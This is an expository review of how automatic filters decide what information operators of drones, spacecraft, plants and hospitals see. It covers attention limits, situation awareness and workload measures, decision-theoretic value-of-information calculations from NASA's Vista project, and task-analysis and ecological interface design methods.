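# Systems that show operators only the information they need for a decision: design and evidence

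## Why operators are shown too much, and what a filter can do about it

People who supervise drones, spacecraft, power plants, hospital patients or computer networks do most of that work through screens, which usually show more than anyone can read in the time available. An operator is a person who monitors a system or situation through displays and must decide when and how to act. A filter is any automatic process that controls what the operator sees, how prominently, or in how much detail. Filters range from a single rule that removes distant objects from a map to a language model that condenses a night of log entries into a paragraph. Researchers study whether the operator and system together make better decisions, and what happens when the system hides something important.

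The operator of a military drone works with video from the aircraft's camera and a command and control map, which is often on a separate display. Zak, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *GiCoMAF*, mocked up such a map for a battalion capturing an urban neighbourhood, with the battle plan in dark blue, allied forces in light blue, enemy forces in red and neutral parties in green. The operator uses the map to make sense of the video and work out whose vehicle is in view, whether friendly troops are in the next street, where to point the camera and whether to warn the battalion. The operator may also be navigating the aircraft and talking on the radio.

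The map is crowded because many units share it. A supply route that matters to a logistics officer is clutter to the drone operator, but it has to stay on the map. The standard remedy is to sort the symbols into layers and let the operator switch layers off. This hides useful symbols along with useless ones, and operators have to do the switching by hand at the busiest points of a mission. Zak and colleagues report that some operators give up on the map and rely on the video alone, and they propose a filter that evaluates each symbol separately. They also retell press accounts of a helicopter strike in Afghanistan in February 2010 that killed 23 civilians. Army officials later told a newspaper that they blamed information overload among the drone's operators, who had not reported that civilians were in the trucks. This explanation does not establish whether any display would have changed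 the outcome.

More sensors and better networks give operators more information to handle. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes simulated missile control in which operators performed significantly worse when supervising 16 missiles than when supervising 8 or 12. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, experienced drone operators coped with two video feeds but struggled with three, although the three-feed task also covered a wider area. Operators in industrial control rooms can face an alarm flood, a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them.

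### Attention, memory and missed changes

People notice what their current task requires and can miss the rest of a scene, even something large and in plain view. In a well-known experiment, viewers counted basketball passes in a video while a person in a gorilla suit walked on, beat their chest and left. About half of the viewers did not notice the gorilla.

Working memory, which keeps information in mind for immediate use, holds only a handful of items. An operator who looks away from a map with 50 moving symbols for half a minute cannot compare the new picture with the old one, because most of the old one was never in memory. The symbols have also moved. St. John and Smallman (2006) point out in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that the operator must first work out which of the many similar symbols now on the screen was previously at a given spot, and that this becomes guesswork after a long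 gap.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change that happens while something interrupts vision, even as briefly as a blink. *The hazards of perception* describes a study in which a stranger stopped to talk to a pedestrian, workmen carried a door between them, and a second person took the stranger's place behind the door. Half of the pedestrians did not notice the switch.

Operators can also miss changes on displays with few objects. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) tested participants on a naval combat display with eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of the trials, participants needed two or more attempts to pick out the object that had changed. On 15% of trials, they made three wrong choices and from then on did no better than chance.

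St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) ran a busier test in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*. They asked 35 people, recruited from the general public, universities and their own company, to watch about 50 aircraft around a ship and report significant changes, such as an aircraft turning toward the ship or suddenly losing altitude. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 or 120 seconds while the aircraft kept moving. Participants took 34% longer to report changes that had happened while the screen was blank, even though the blank time itself wasn't counted. St. John and Smallman report that participants who had only the map and the aircraft data missed as many as 48% of the changes that happened during an interruption, and 30% of those that happened while the screen was visible.

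The 30% means that designers cannot assume operators will see an item just because it is on the screen. *Supporting dynamic change detection* reports that people in simulated air traffic control missed even changes they were looking straight at. Designers and operators both tend to overestimate what operators will notice. Operators' liking for a display is also poor evidence that it helps them. One group in the aircraft study had a button that replayed the interrupted period at 20 times normal speed. They did worse than people with no aid because watching the replay used up time, but they kept pressing the button about 30 times a session until the end.

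### Situation awareness and workload

Researchers can rarely count good and bad decisions in real operations, so to judge whether a display helps, they often measure two things that should influence those decisions. One is situation awareness, or knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a drone operator with good situation awareness notices a truck, realises that it is heading for allied troops, and expects it to reach them in two minutes.

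The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) freezes a simulation without warning and asks operators questions that have right and wrong answers, such as where the nearest enemy unit is. Freezing disrupts the task and is impossible in a real battle. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids freezing the task by having operators rate themselves afterwards. Its score is their understanding of the situation, minus the demand on their attention, plus the attention they had available. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used SART with 44 air traffic control graduates. Those who took a phone call of about 15 seconds during the task scored 73 on average, against 86 for the others. But because the formula includes demand on attention, a phone call could lower someone's score without affecting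 their understanding of the traffic. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which synthesizes 14 systematic reviews, found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT and reported that self-ratings often don't match results from questions that have right answers.

Even a sound measure of situation awareness predicts performance only loosely. Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so the link may be strong in some tasks and absent in others. A newer analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reports a moderate association. Either way, showing that a filter raises situation awareness does not prove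 that it improves decisions in the task at hand.

Workload, the mental effort a task demands, is the other common measure. Researchers assess it through ratings, performance (often on a second task that operators do with their spare capacity), or bodily signals such as heart rate and eye movements. *Developing an Integrated Evaluation Model for Physician Comprehensive Workload* lists the same three types of measure. The most widely used questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* describes a version in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own success, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. Only one of the six scales concerns success, and operators fill it in without knowing what they missed.

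Lower workload is not enough as a goal for filtering, because operators can report less work and still make more errors. In the aircraft study, one group saw a small red triangle on every aircraft that had changed and heard a pop when the change happened. Another group got a table that described each change in words, with the time and the aircraft's number. Both groups rated their workload lower than people with the other displays did. The table group made the fewest errors and missed no changes. The triangle group also missed few changes, but it made more errors than any other group, including the one with no aid. The triangles marked which aircraft had changed but not how, and St. John and colleagues conclude that people guessed.

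Operators can also respond faster while working harder mentally. In *Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people supervised a simulated drone and reported changes in the wind. They responded in 1.67 seconds on average with cues on the skin, compared with 2.61 seconds with visual cues. However, eye tracking indicated a higher mental load with the skin cues, and the reports were no more accurate. Having too little to do may also harm performance. Cummings and colleagues draw performance as a curve that falls under both low and high workload, but their missile results support only the fall under high workload.

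### What a filter can do to an item

The crudest way to filter a display is to hide items. *User interface design for military AR applications* (2019) describes a filter that does this for augmented reality, which overlays symbols on the soldier's view of the real world. The filter defines a zone around the operation and another around each object, covering the area the object could affect. It hides any object whose zone does not overlap the operation's zone. A separate rule keeps vital items on display wherever they are, and the user can turn the overall amount of information up or down. The overlap calculation ignores buildings and terrain because the designers could not rely on having that data.

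Dimming less important information is gentler than hiding it. In an air-defence study that St. John and Smallman summarise, a system used simple rules to estimate how threatening each aircraft was and faded the symbols of the less threatening ones. Performance improved substantially, and operators could still check the faded aircraft. Designers call both hiding and dimming "decluttering".

A filter can also leave everything on the display and add a salience cue, which is a colour, flash, message or sound that draws attention to one item. The red triangles were salience cues. Another option is to rank items, for instance by time or threat, so that the operator starts at the top and stops when time runs out.

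Summarising replaces many items with a few. Cummings and colleagues showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The users agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but they felt that the condensed graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem. One answer is to reveal detail in stages. The aircraft map, for example, hid each aircraft's exact altitude and identification number until the participant clicked on its symbol.

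Finally, a filter can hold non-urgent messages until the operator is between steps of a task, when they are less disruptive than in the middle of a step. People in mission control already do this for each other by listening on open radio circuits for a lull before they interrupt.

These methods differ in how easily an operator can recover from a filtering mistake. An operator can still spot a dimmed aircraft or scroll down a ranked list, but has no reason to look for a hidden item unless they already suspect it exists. Milder methods leave more on the screen to read, and an aid also takes attention. The change table that did so well in the aircraft study was tested by the researchers who developed it, with about seven people using each display. But when *Supporting dynamic change detection* tested a change-history table in simulated air traffic control, people detected fewer changes with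 it, perhaps because reading the table took attention they could not spare.

### Wrongly hidden and wrongly shown

Information is decision-relevant if it could change which action is best. A filter errs when it leaves out an item the decision needs (a wrongly hidden item) or presents one the decision does not need (a wrongly shown item).

Suppose a map holds 200 symbols, of which 20 are relevant to the decision. The filter gives every symbol a relevance score and shows those above a threshold. Some relevant symbols score low, and some irrelevant ones score high. The counts below are invented. The last column assumes an operator who has time to take in 40 symbols and picks them at random.

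| Filter setting | Symbols on screen | Wrongly hidden | Wrongly shown | Relevant symbols the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 0 | 180 | 4 |
| Low threshold | 109 | 1 | 90 | 7 |
| Medium threshold | 46 | 4 | 30 | 14 |
| High threshold | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Raising the threshold removes irrelevant symbols but also some relevant ones. The filter can show fewer irrelevant symbols and hide fewer relevant ones only if its score separates the two more accurately.

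The last column shows the benefit of filtering. Without a filter, the map shows all 20 symbols that matter, but the operator sees only 4 of them. At the medium threshold, the filter hides 4 of the 20, and the operator sees 14. These figures assume that operators look at random. Real operators look where they expect trouble, so the true gain would be smaller, and it might vanish for a skilled operator in a familiar situation. The case against filtering is that the operator cannot find the 4 hidden symbols on that screen, however carefully they look, and these may include one that would have changed the decision.

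The high threshold makes the fewest errors in total, 15, but hides half of what mattered, so the total alone can't settle where the threshold should go. A designer can count a wrongly hidden item as many times worse than a wrongly shown one, but the filter may then show almost everything. When Zak and colleagues trained models to rate map symbols, they set the heaviest penalty on classing a very important symbol as a distraction, and two of their four types of model ended up rating almost everything very important. A rule that always shows vital items, like the one in the augmented reality system, helps only with dangers that somebody listed in advance.

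Wrongly hidden items are harder to detect than wrongly shown ones, which operators see all day and complain about. A hidden item doesn't appear on the screen, so people may learn of the error only from an accident report. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic aid's output or to miss what it leaves out, makes operators even less likely to notice the omission.

Judging a filter therefore takes several kinds of evidence. Decision theory can put a value on showing an item, given what the operator would do with it. Analysts study the work itself to learn what operators need at each point in a job. Experiments can isolate the effect of one display on decisions, and researchers can make the filter fail on purpose, which nobody would do in a working hospital or power plant. Experiments can also test whether a language model's summary keeps what the reader needed. Field trials and usage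 records show whether a benefit lasts once people use the system every day and learn to ignore parts of it. For rare disasters, the main evidence is alarm logs and accident investigations, which can document what was on the screen but seldom establish what would have happened with a different one. Pooled analyses of many experiments compare how well operator and system decide together with how well each decides alone.

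## Theory: calculating whether an item is worth showing

An item on a display can improve a decision only if it changes what the operator does. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, built a calculation on this idea while designing screens for the NASA flight controllers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. They assume that a computer already has all the sensor readings and must choose which ones to show. The drawback of showing a reading is the time the operator needs to read it, and during an engine failure there may be only seconds.

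### Expected value of revealed information

The calculation starts with a list of states the system might be in, such as "engine fault" or "failed sensor", and a list of actions. Experts give each combination of action and state a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome would be. A statistical model estimates the probability of each state from whatever readings it receives. To get an action's expected utility, the computer multiplies the action's utility in each state by that state's probability and adds up the results.

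Horvitz and Barry run the model twice. With all the readings, the model gives the best available estimate of what is happening, and the action with the highest expected utility is the "gold-standard" action. With only the displayed readings, the model gives the estimate that an expert would form from the screen, and they assume that the operator takes whichever action looks best on that estimate. The two actions may differ. To judge how good the operator's action really is, they go back to the probabilities that use all the readings:

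*Value of a display = the sum, over all states, of (utility of the operator's action in that state × probability of that state given all the readings)*

The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) is the value of the display with an extra item minus its value without that item. If the item doesn't change the operator's action, its EVRI is zero.

Suppose a pressure reading drops during an engine burn, and either the engine has a fault or a sensor has failed. Using invented numbers, stopping the burn is worth 60 points in both cases. Continuing is worth 100 if only a sensor has failed and 0 if the engine has a fault, so it is the better choice only when the chance of an engine fault is below 0.4. From the display, the operator puts that chance at 0.7. Continuing then looks worth only 30 points, so the operator stops the burn.

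The computer also holds two readings that are not on the display. They come from independent sensors, and both are reassuring. Either one alone would lower the chance of a real fault to 0.5, and the two together would lower it to 0.3. (The display puts the odds of a real fault at 7 to 3, and each hidden reading multiplies those odds by 3/7.)

| Hidden readings shown | Chance of a real fault, as the operator sees it | Operator's action | Value, given all the readings | EVRI |
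|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | Stop | 60 | |
| First only | 0.5 | Stop | 60 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.5 | Stop | 60 | 0 |
| Both | 0.3 | Continue | 70 | 10 |

A filter that scores items one at a time gives both readings a score of zero and hides them. The operator then stops a burn that should have continued and loses 10 points.

Krause and Guestrin's *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* describes the general problem of choosing which readings to observe. Simple search methods work well when each new item adds less the more items are already there. The value of information for a decision doesn't follow this pattern, because it may take several observations to change an action. Checking every combination would solve the problem, but 20 hidden readings have more than a million combinations, and each further reading doubles the number. The paper proves that choosing the best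 set of readings is intractable even for two sensors whose readings are related. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* gives an efficient algorithm that guarantees roughly 63% of the best possible reduction in uncertainty, but reducing uncertainty is not the same as improving a decision.

Horvitz and Barry suggest scoring items one at a time, looking a few steps ahead, or scoring whole panels of related readings. The last option would help the operator in the engine example if both readings were on the same panel.

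A simulation in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) gives some idea of how much accuracy these shortcuts lose. It used survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated reader saw a few facts about each home and had to infer the rest, including its market value. A reader who saw nothing had an error of 1 on the paper's scale. Showing the best three facts for each home, found by checking every combination, cut the error to 0.228. Picking the facts one at a time, taking account of those already chosen, gave 0.249. Scoring each fact separately and showing the top three gave 0.342, because this method ignores overlap between facts.

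The step-by-step search therefore came close to the best result. But estimating a price is an easy case for this method, because every useful fact moves the estimate a little. In the engine example, the decision doesn't change until the evidence crosses a threshold, and step-by-step methods are most likely to fail on decisions of this kind.

EVRI can also be negative. Suppose the operator again starts at 0.7, but one hidden reading is reassuring and would lower the chance to 0.3 on its own, while another would bring it back up to 0.7. An operator who sees only the reassuring reading continues the burn. Given all the readings, continuing is worth 30 and stopping is worth 60, so showing only the reassuring reading has an EVRI of −30. That reading is accurate, but the operator makes the worse choice because the other one stays hidden.

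The value of information, the usual measure in decision theory, can't be negative because a decision-maker can always ignore a signal, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains. This measure averages over all the values a reading might take, before anyone has seen it. EVRI can be negative because it evaluates one particular reading, which the computer already has along with all the information it is withholding. The operator doesn't have the withheld information and so can't tell that the reading should be ignored.

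### Charging for the operator's time

EVRI leaves out the time an operator spends reading. Horvitz and Barry correct this by making the utility of an action depend on when the operator takes it. The result, net EVRI, is the gain from showing an item after accounting for the delay caused by reading it.

Suppose the operator in the engine example loses 2 points for each second spent reading. The two hidden readings together are worth 10 points, so showing them helps only if the operator can read both in less than 5 seconds. If reading takes 4 seconds, the net gain is 2 points. If it takes 6, the operator would have done better to stop the burn immediately. A reading with an EVRI of zero always has a negative net value, because reading it takes time without improving the decision.

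Treating every second of delay as equally harmful is a simplification. For the Shuttle, an expert estimated how the probability of an engine exploding rises the longer a burn continues during a propellant failure. Delay is dangerous if the fault is real but mostly harmless if a sensor has failed, so it can change which action is best. The burden of reading is harder to quantify, and Horvitz and Barry left it to future psychological research to establish how much clutter delays or confuses people.

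Often the choice is between showing an item now and showing it later. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes the Notification Platform, a system for office workers. It estimates how busy a person is from their calendar, computer activity, and the sound and video in their office. For each message, it takes the value of an alert now and subtracts both the value of seeing the message later and the harm done by interrupting. If the result is negative, the system holds the message. A message that will be just as useful in an hour therefore never justifies an interruption, however important it is. The result depends heavily on the harm value, which users set with sliders.

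### Operators who reason differently from the model

EVRI assumes that operators draw the right conclusions from what they see. The expected value of displayed information (EVDI) drops this assumption. Horvitz and Barry replace the operator's single best action with a probability for each action the operator might take after seeing the display:

*Value of a display = the sum, over all actions, of (probability that the operator takes the action × expected utility of the action given all the readings and the delay)*

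EVDI is again the value with the extra item minus the value without it. Suppose a trainee in the engine example sees both hidden readings but trusts them enough to continue only 40% of the time. The value of the display is then 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 64. The gain is 4 points instead of 10, and showing the readings is worthwhile only if the trainee can read them in less than 2 seconds.

Horvitz and Barry asked trainers to help predict what trainees would believe. The trainers started with the expert model of the engine, deleted the distinctions and connections that trainees tended not to know about, and estimated the probabilities again. To predict actions from these beliefs, one version of the method assumed that trainees always chose the action they thought best. A more cautious version assumed only that they were more likely to choose it. Horvitz and Barry thought EVDI would be most useful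 for training, since only experts made decisions during a mission. They were also concerned about how much work it took to build the models.

When an operator misuses the most informative item, hiding it can reduce their error. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an algorithm decides which of three tests a doctor should run. The first test is the most informative, but the doctor gives its result more than twice the weight it deserves. The doctor's average squared error is 0.14 with no tests, 0.2525 with all three, and 0.0925 with only the second and third.

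The doctor then never learns to read the first test. If doctors could learn a test's proper weight from using it once, showing all three tests would produce a lower total error by the third patient, with almost all of that error coming from the first patient. Real learning is slower and involves more mistakes. A filter may therefore need to show the same person different information in an emergency than in training.

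EVDI can also be higher for a display that misleads someone into a better decision. Suppose a nervous trainee sees just one of the two hidden readings and, half the time, decides to continue. The value of the display rises from 60 to 65, even though that one reading doesn't justify continuing. Noti and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their own model, which doesn't formally distinguish simplifying a problem for someone from manipulating them.

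Operators may also draw conclusions from what a system leaves out. Guo and Spiess distinguish people who take the highlighted facts at face value from people who also consider why the algorithm chose them. An algorithm can convey more to the second group. Suppose there are two indicators, each either on or off, and the algorithm shows the first when they match and the second when they differ. People who know this rule can work out both indicators from the one they see, whereas others learn only that one.

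Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for people who can decode it may serve everyone else arbitrarily badly, and they recommend designing for people who take facts at face value. The same problem could arise in a control room. An operator who believes that the filter shows everything important might conclude from an unchanged screen that all is well. That conclusion would be wrong in the engine example if the filter scored readings one at a time.

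### Vista at NASA Mission Control

Horvitz and Barry developed these measures as part of Vista, a project that began in 1991. A Shuttle mission sent more than 25,000 real-time measurements to Mission Control in Houston, where several teams monitored them. The propulsion team was responsible for the small thrusters that steered the Shuttle and the two large engines that moved it between orbits and returned it to Earth. If a large engine developed a problem during a critical burn, the team had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect propellant. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole spacecraft, while stopping too soon could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere. The team's main screen showed a crowded, fixed page of data on all the engines. To see trends, controllers had to call up another page with a large table of numbers.

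Vista used a Bayesian network, a model that connects possible causes with their observable effects and records how probable each effect is, given its causes. The software worked back from sensor readings to their likely causes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues) describes an early network for one of the large engines. Two sensors measured the pressure in the engine's helium tank, and the network allowed for the possibility that a low reading came from a faulty sensor. Experienced controllers already suspected a sensor if its reading went up and down in a regular wave, or rose when the real quantity could only fall. *Vista Goes Online* (Barry, Horvitz and colleagues) reports that controllers often had to work after many of the main sensors had stopped functioning. The network then relied on secondary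 sensors and on how common each fault was.

Each engine had its own panel in a fixed part of the screen. The panel normally showed a short summary and expanded when the network detected a likely problem. In the early prototype, two lists of possible faults then appeared, one ranked by probability and the other by probability multiplied by the loss delay would cause, so that an unlikely but urgent fault could move to the top. Clicking a fault brought up the relevant trends.

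Vista-II, the version for use during missions, also ranked four actions by expected utility: continue, stop, or switch to one of two backup arrangements. Controllers could open any display from a menu and override the automatic choices. They could also set how probable a fault had to be before the detailed diagnosis appeared. Another setting froze the diagnosis once a fault became probable enough, because some faults are easiest to identify at the start and later look like something else. However, freezing would also preserve a first diagnosis that was wrong.

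Horvitz and Barry state that Vista-II went into service at Mission Control in 1993, but *Vista Goes Online* (1994) describes it as still being certified. EVRI came later, and in 1995 it was running in a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, where it determined which readings to highlight in colour.

Vista showed that engineers could build such a system for a real control room, but none of the three papers on it compares controllers' decisions with and without the system, and no controlled comparison appears to have been published since. The propulsion team was enthusiastic when it reviewed the first prototype, and Horvitz and Barry report similar enthusiasm from experts and trainees for later versions. As with the replay button in the aircraft study, this enthusiasm does not prove that the display helped. Barry and colleagues write that the model's settings worked extremely well in "rigorous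 tests", but they give no results.

### Why not simply recommend an action?

A computer that can calculate EVRI could instead tell the operator what to do, because it already has the probabilities and utilities needed to find the best action. In the engine example, it must calculate that continuing beats stopping by 70 to 60 to determine that the two hidden readings are worth showing. It could display "continue" instead of the readings, which would be quicker to read. If the model is right and the operator follows the advice, no selection of readings can lead to a better decision.

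The same objection applies to the housing simulation. When the algorithm picked ten facts for each home, the simulated reader's error was 0.160, compared with 0.236 for a reader who saw all 43. Guo and Spiess attribute the difference to noise that weakly related facts add to the reader's estimate. But the algorithm chose each fact by checking how far it moved the reader toward the right answers, including the home's actual market value. An algorithm with that information could have displayed the value itself. A real system would have to estimate it, so the advantage of showing fewer facts would probably be smaller.

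The main objection is that the model is incomplete and the operator may know things it omits. Vista's probabilities and utilities came from surveys of flight controllers, and the utilities reflected their "gut feeling" about the right response to each fault. Horvitz and Barry wanted later systems to estimate how reliable their own diagnoses were and to detect when a person was likely to have deeper insight.

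Suppose the crew in the engine example has just reported a loud bang by radio. The model covers only sensor readings, so it leaves out the bang. If a bang is four times as likely with a real fault as with a failed sensor, the chance of a real fault rises from 0.3 to about 0.63, and continuing is worth only 37. An operator who has seen both hidden readings can add the bang to the other evidence and stop, but one who has seen only the word "continue" has to guess how strong the case for continuing was.

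Under this argument, the computer could leave out the readings, show only a 0.3 chance of a real fault, and let the operator choose what to do. This would be a status display, which describes the situation, rather than a recommendation display, which suggests an action. The readings become useful when the operator has reason to doubt one of them. An operator who knows that a sensor was unreliable last week can discount its reading, but can't easily remove its influence from a finished probability. Guo and Spiess similarly argue for highlighting facts, which people can check, over showing summaries by language models, which may contain errors.

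The reply is stronger the more often operators have useful knowledge of their own and combine it correctly with what they see. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives a way to measure what an AI knows that a person does not. Experiments have also compared status and recommendation displays directly. A trainee who knows nothing beyond what is on the screen would do better with a recommendation, if the model is sound.

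An incomplete model is also a problem for EVRI. If the engine has a fault that is missing from the network, the reading that would reveal it may have no effect on the probabilities of the included faults. Its EVRI is then zero and the filter hides it, even if an experienced controller would have recognised the problem at once. The filter can also hide a useful reading when the operator has information that is not in the model. In the engine example, each hidden reading has an EVRI of zero on its own, but either would be enough to change the decision if a colleague's remark had already lowered the operator's estimate from 0.7 to 0.5.

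The reply to the objection is therefore a reason to show operators the evidence, but also a reason not to hide any of it. Operators can see a bad recommendation and reject it, but they can't check evidence that is hidden. Horvitz and Barry proposed a more cautious use of EVRI, in which everything stays on the screen and the score controls only the highlighting. The Vista-III prototype used EVRI this way, so operators could still find a reading that had a wrong score.

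## Work analysis: finding out what operators need to see

Vista could score a sensor reading only because flight controllers had told its designers which faults were possible, what the team could do about them and which readings mattered. Any filter depends on a similar description of the operators' job. Designers get it by interviewing operators, watching them work and studying the system they control, usually before they have a new display to test.

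### Interviews and goal-directed task analysis

Operators often describe what they need by naming readings, such as altitude or airspeed. Goal-directed task analysis is an interview method for finding out what the readings are for. The analyst establishes the operator's goals, then the decisions each goal involves, then the information each decision requires. If a pilot names altitude, the analyst asks why. The pilot may want to know how far the aircraft has strayed from its assigned altitude, or how far it is above the terrain. A display could show either directly. Analysts also record information that operators want but no existing sensor provides.

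Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, applied the method to a difficult wharf on the Saint Lawrence river in Canada, where ships have to turn 90 degrees to enter the basin. Eight pilots, with an average of 14 years' experience, each talked through the manoeuvre for one to two hours while watching a video of a docking. The analysis produced 8 main goals, 50 sub-goals and decisions, and 116 pieces of information.

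Most of the 116 items are things a pilot must perceive. For the turn into the basin, these include the wind, current, engine power, and the ship's position and speed. Another 26 are things the pilot must understand, such as how far the wind and current will push the ship off course. The last 10 are predictions, such as where the ship will be during the turn. A display of raw readings would leave pilots to work out the last two groups themselves.

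A filter needs more than such a list. Goal-directed task analysis deliberately leaves out the order and priority of goals because these change with the situation, so the filter also has to detect which goal the pilot is pursuing. Otherwise it has to keep all 116 items on the screen.

Interviewers can ask separately how soon operators need each piece of information. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles about a future job in which one person supervises several vehicles. They asked eight Air Force trainers what a supervisor would need to know immediately when software detects a problem, and what could wait until the supervisor asked for it. The trainers wanted the type and severity of the problem at once, but were willing to look up exactly how long it would last. The interviewers did not ask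 which display the trainers would like, because people can prefer displays that do not help them.

The interviews also revealed needs that existing displays did not meet. Pilots of the Reaper drone get the same altitude alert for a deviation that will correct itself and for one that will not, and they have to check other displays to tell which it is. Some operators write starting values on their screens in dry-erase marker to see how far a reading has moved.

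People may not think to mention habits like these in an interview. Haffaci and colleagues acknowledge that their pilots relied on memory and could describe only what they knew explicitly. The team could not watch them at work because of the COVID-19 pandemic. A reading that a pilot checks without thinking could therefore be missing from the list, and a filter built from that list would hide it.

Interviews can also show that operators want a ranking without showing how to calculate it. For *Data Representation Structure to Support Clinical Decision-Making* (2024), Yakob, Laliberté and colleagues observed a children's intensive care unit in Montreal and interviewed 11 of its clinicians. They designed a prototype with views of the whole unit, each patient and each body system. Clinicians could sort patients by how critical their condition was, but the team left defining "critical" and testing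 the prototype with users to later research.

### The abstraction hierarchy

Cognitive work analysis starts with the system being controlled, then turns to the operator's tasks, strategies and skills. Its main tool for the first step is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Describing an industrial plant usually takes five levels. The table shows them for an invented system in which a pump fills a tank, a heater warms the water and an outlet pipe delivers it to customers.

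| Level | What it describes | Tank system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Deliver 6 litres of water a minute at 40°C |
| Abstract function | Laws and balances that must hold | Water in, minus water out, equals the change in the tank's contents; a similar balance holds for heat |
| Generalised function | Processes that achieve the purpose | Filling, storing, heating, delivering |
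| Physical function | Components and what they can do | A pump that moves up to 12 litres a minute, a 15-kilowatt heater, two valves |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | The pump is in the basement and the tank is upstairs |

Operators go down a level to see how the system does something and up a level to see why. If customers complain of cold water, the operator can start at the top and see that the temperature is too low. The heat balance shows that too little heat is entering the tank, so the operator can check the heating process and then the heater, without having to look at the pump.

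*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) cites studies of electronics troubleshooters, computer programmers and nuclear plant operators whose reasoning followed this pattern. The studies support the idea that the hierarchy describes how skilled people narrow down a problem, and so can guide designers on which details those people will want next. They do not show that basing a display on the hierarchy improves decisions.

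### The case against selecting items

Vicente and Rasmussen use the hierarchy to argue against selecting items at all. They divide events into three kinds: familiar events, which operators meet often and know how to handle; rare events, which designers have foreseen and handled with a procedure or an automatic response; and events that neither operators nor designers expected. They say the third kind is the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems.

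Designers commonly decide what to display by listing possible events and working out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one. This method cannot cover an event that nobody listed. Goal-directed task analysis has a similar weakness, because pilots can describe only the decisions they have faced or can imagine.

Vicente and Rasmussen's alternative, ecological interface design, relies on the constraints that a working system obeys, such as the water balance in the tank. A fault breaks at least one of these constraints, so an operator who can see them all can notice that something is wrong, even if nobody has seen that fault before.

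Suppose the tank is refilling, with water entering at 10 litres a minute and leaving at 6. The contents should rise by 4 litres a minute but are rising by only 1, so either the tank is leaking 3 litres a minute or one of the instruments is wrong. None of the three readings is unusual on its own. A filter that selects unusual readings might therefore hide the outflow, and the operator would see only 10 litres a minute coming in and the contents rising by 1, as they would in a sound tank if customers were drawing 9 litres a minute.

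An operator needs every variable in a constraint to check it. Designers cannot know in advance which constraint will break, so Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the display must represent all the constraints that matter to the system's goals. Representing constraints differs from putting every sensor reading on the screen. Control rooms often had a separate dial for each sensor, so operators had to work out the relations between readings in their heads.

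An ecological display shows those relations graphically. For the tank, a designer could show inflow and outflow as two bars joined by a line whose slope indicates how fast the level should be rising. An operator could then see a mismatch without doing any arithmetic. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged an object's size either by eye or by calculation. People who judged by eye were rarely exactly right but always close. More of those who calculated got the exact answer, but their answers were more than ten times as spread out.

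Few experiments supported the proposal at first. *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, a thesis that tested the idea, found no earlier experiment comparing a display based on the abstraction hierarchy with any other type. Vicente and Rasmussen describe a test with a simulated heating and pumping process. One display showed component settings and the variables operators had to control. The other added the higher-level functions. Experts and novices watched the process run normally, develop a fault or violate the laws of physics. They then recalled the final state of the process and diagnosed its behavior.

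Vicente and Rasmussen say the results gave their framework some preliminary support. But the ecological display contained more information than the other one, so the experiment tested the value of adding functional information to a sparse display and did not compare an ecological display with a filter that selects well.

### Replies from those who filter

Designers who filter information can reply that much of an operator's work is predictable. Vicente and Rasmussen discuss an alternative to their own method, the operator function model, which breaks a job into functions, tasks and actions and uses these to select data for what the operator is doing. Researchers had applied it to a manufacturing system and a satellite ground station. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that this model will probably be more useful where work follows procedures, and that their method suits places where unforeseen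 events are a serious threat. But a satellite controller or a ship's pilot can face both procedural work and unforeseen events in one shift.

Another reply is that ecological designers also have to choose what to show. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) describe their own ecological displays for aircraft in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*. One helps pilots avoid terrain and shows how the aircraft will respond over the next few seconds. Another helps them plan a whole flight and omits this short-term response. A pilot pulling up to clear a mountain does not need to think about fuel for the rest of the journey. They conclude that designers must choose which time spans a display will support, and that nobody had yet designed an integrated ecological display for several at once.

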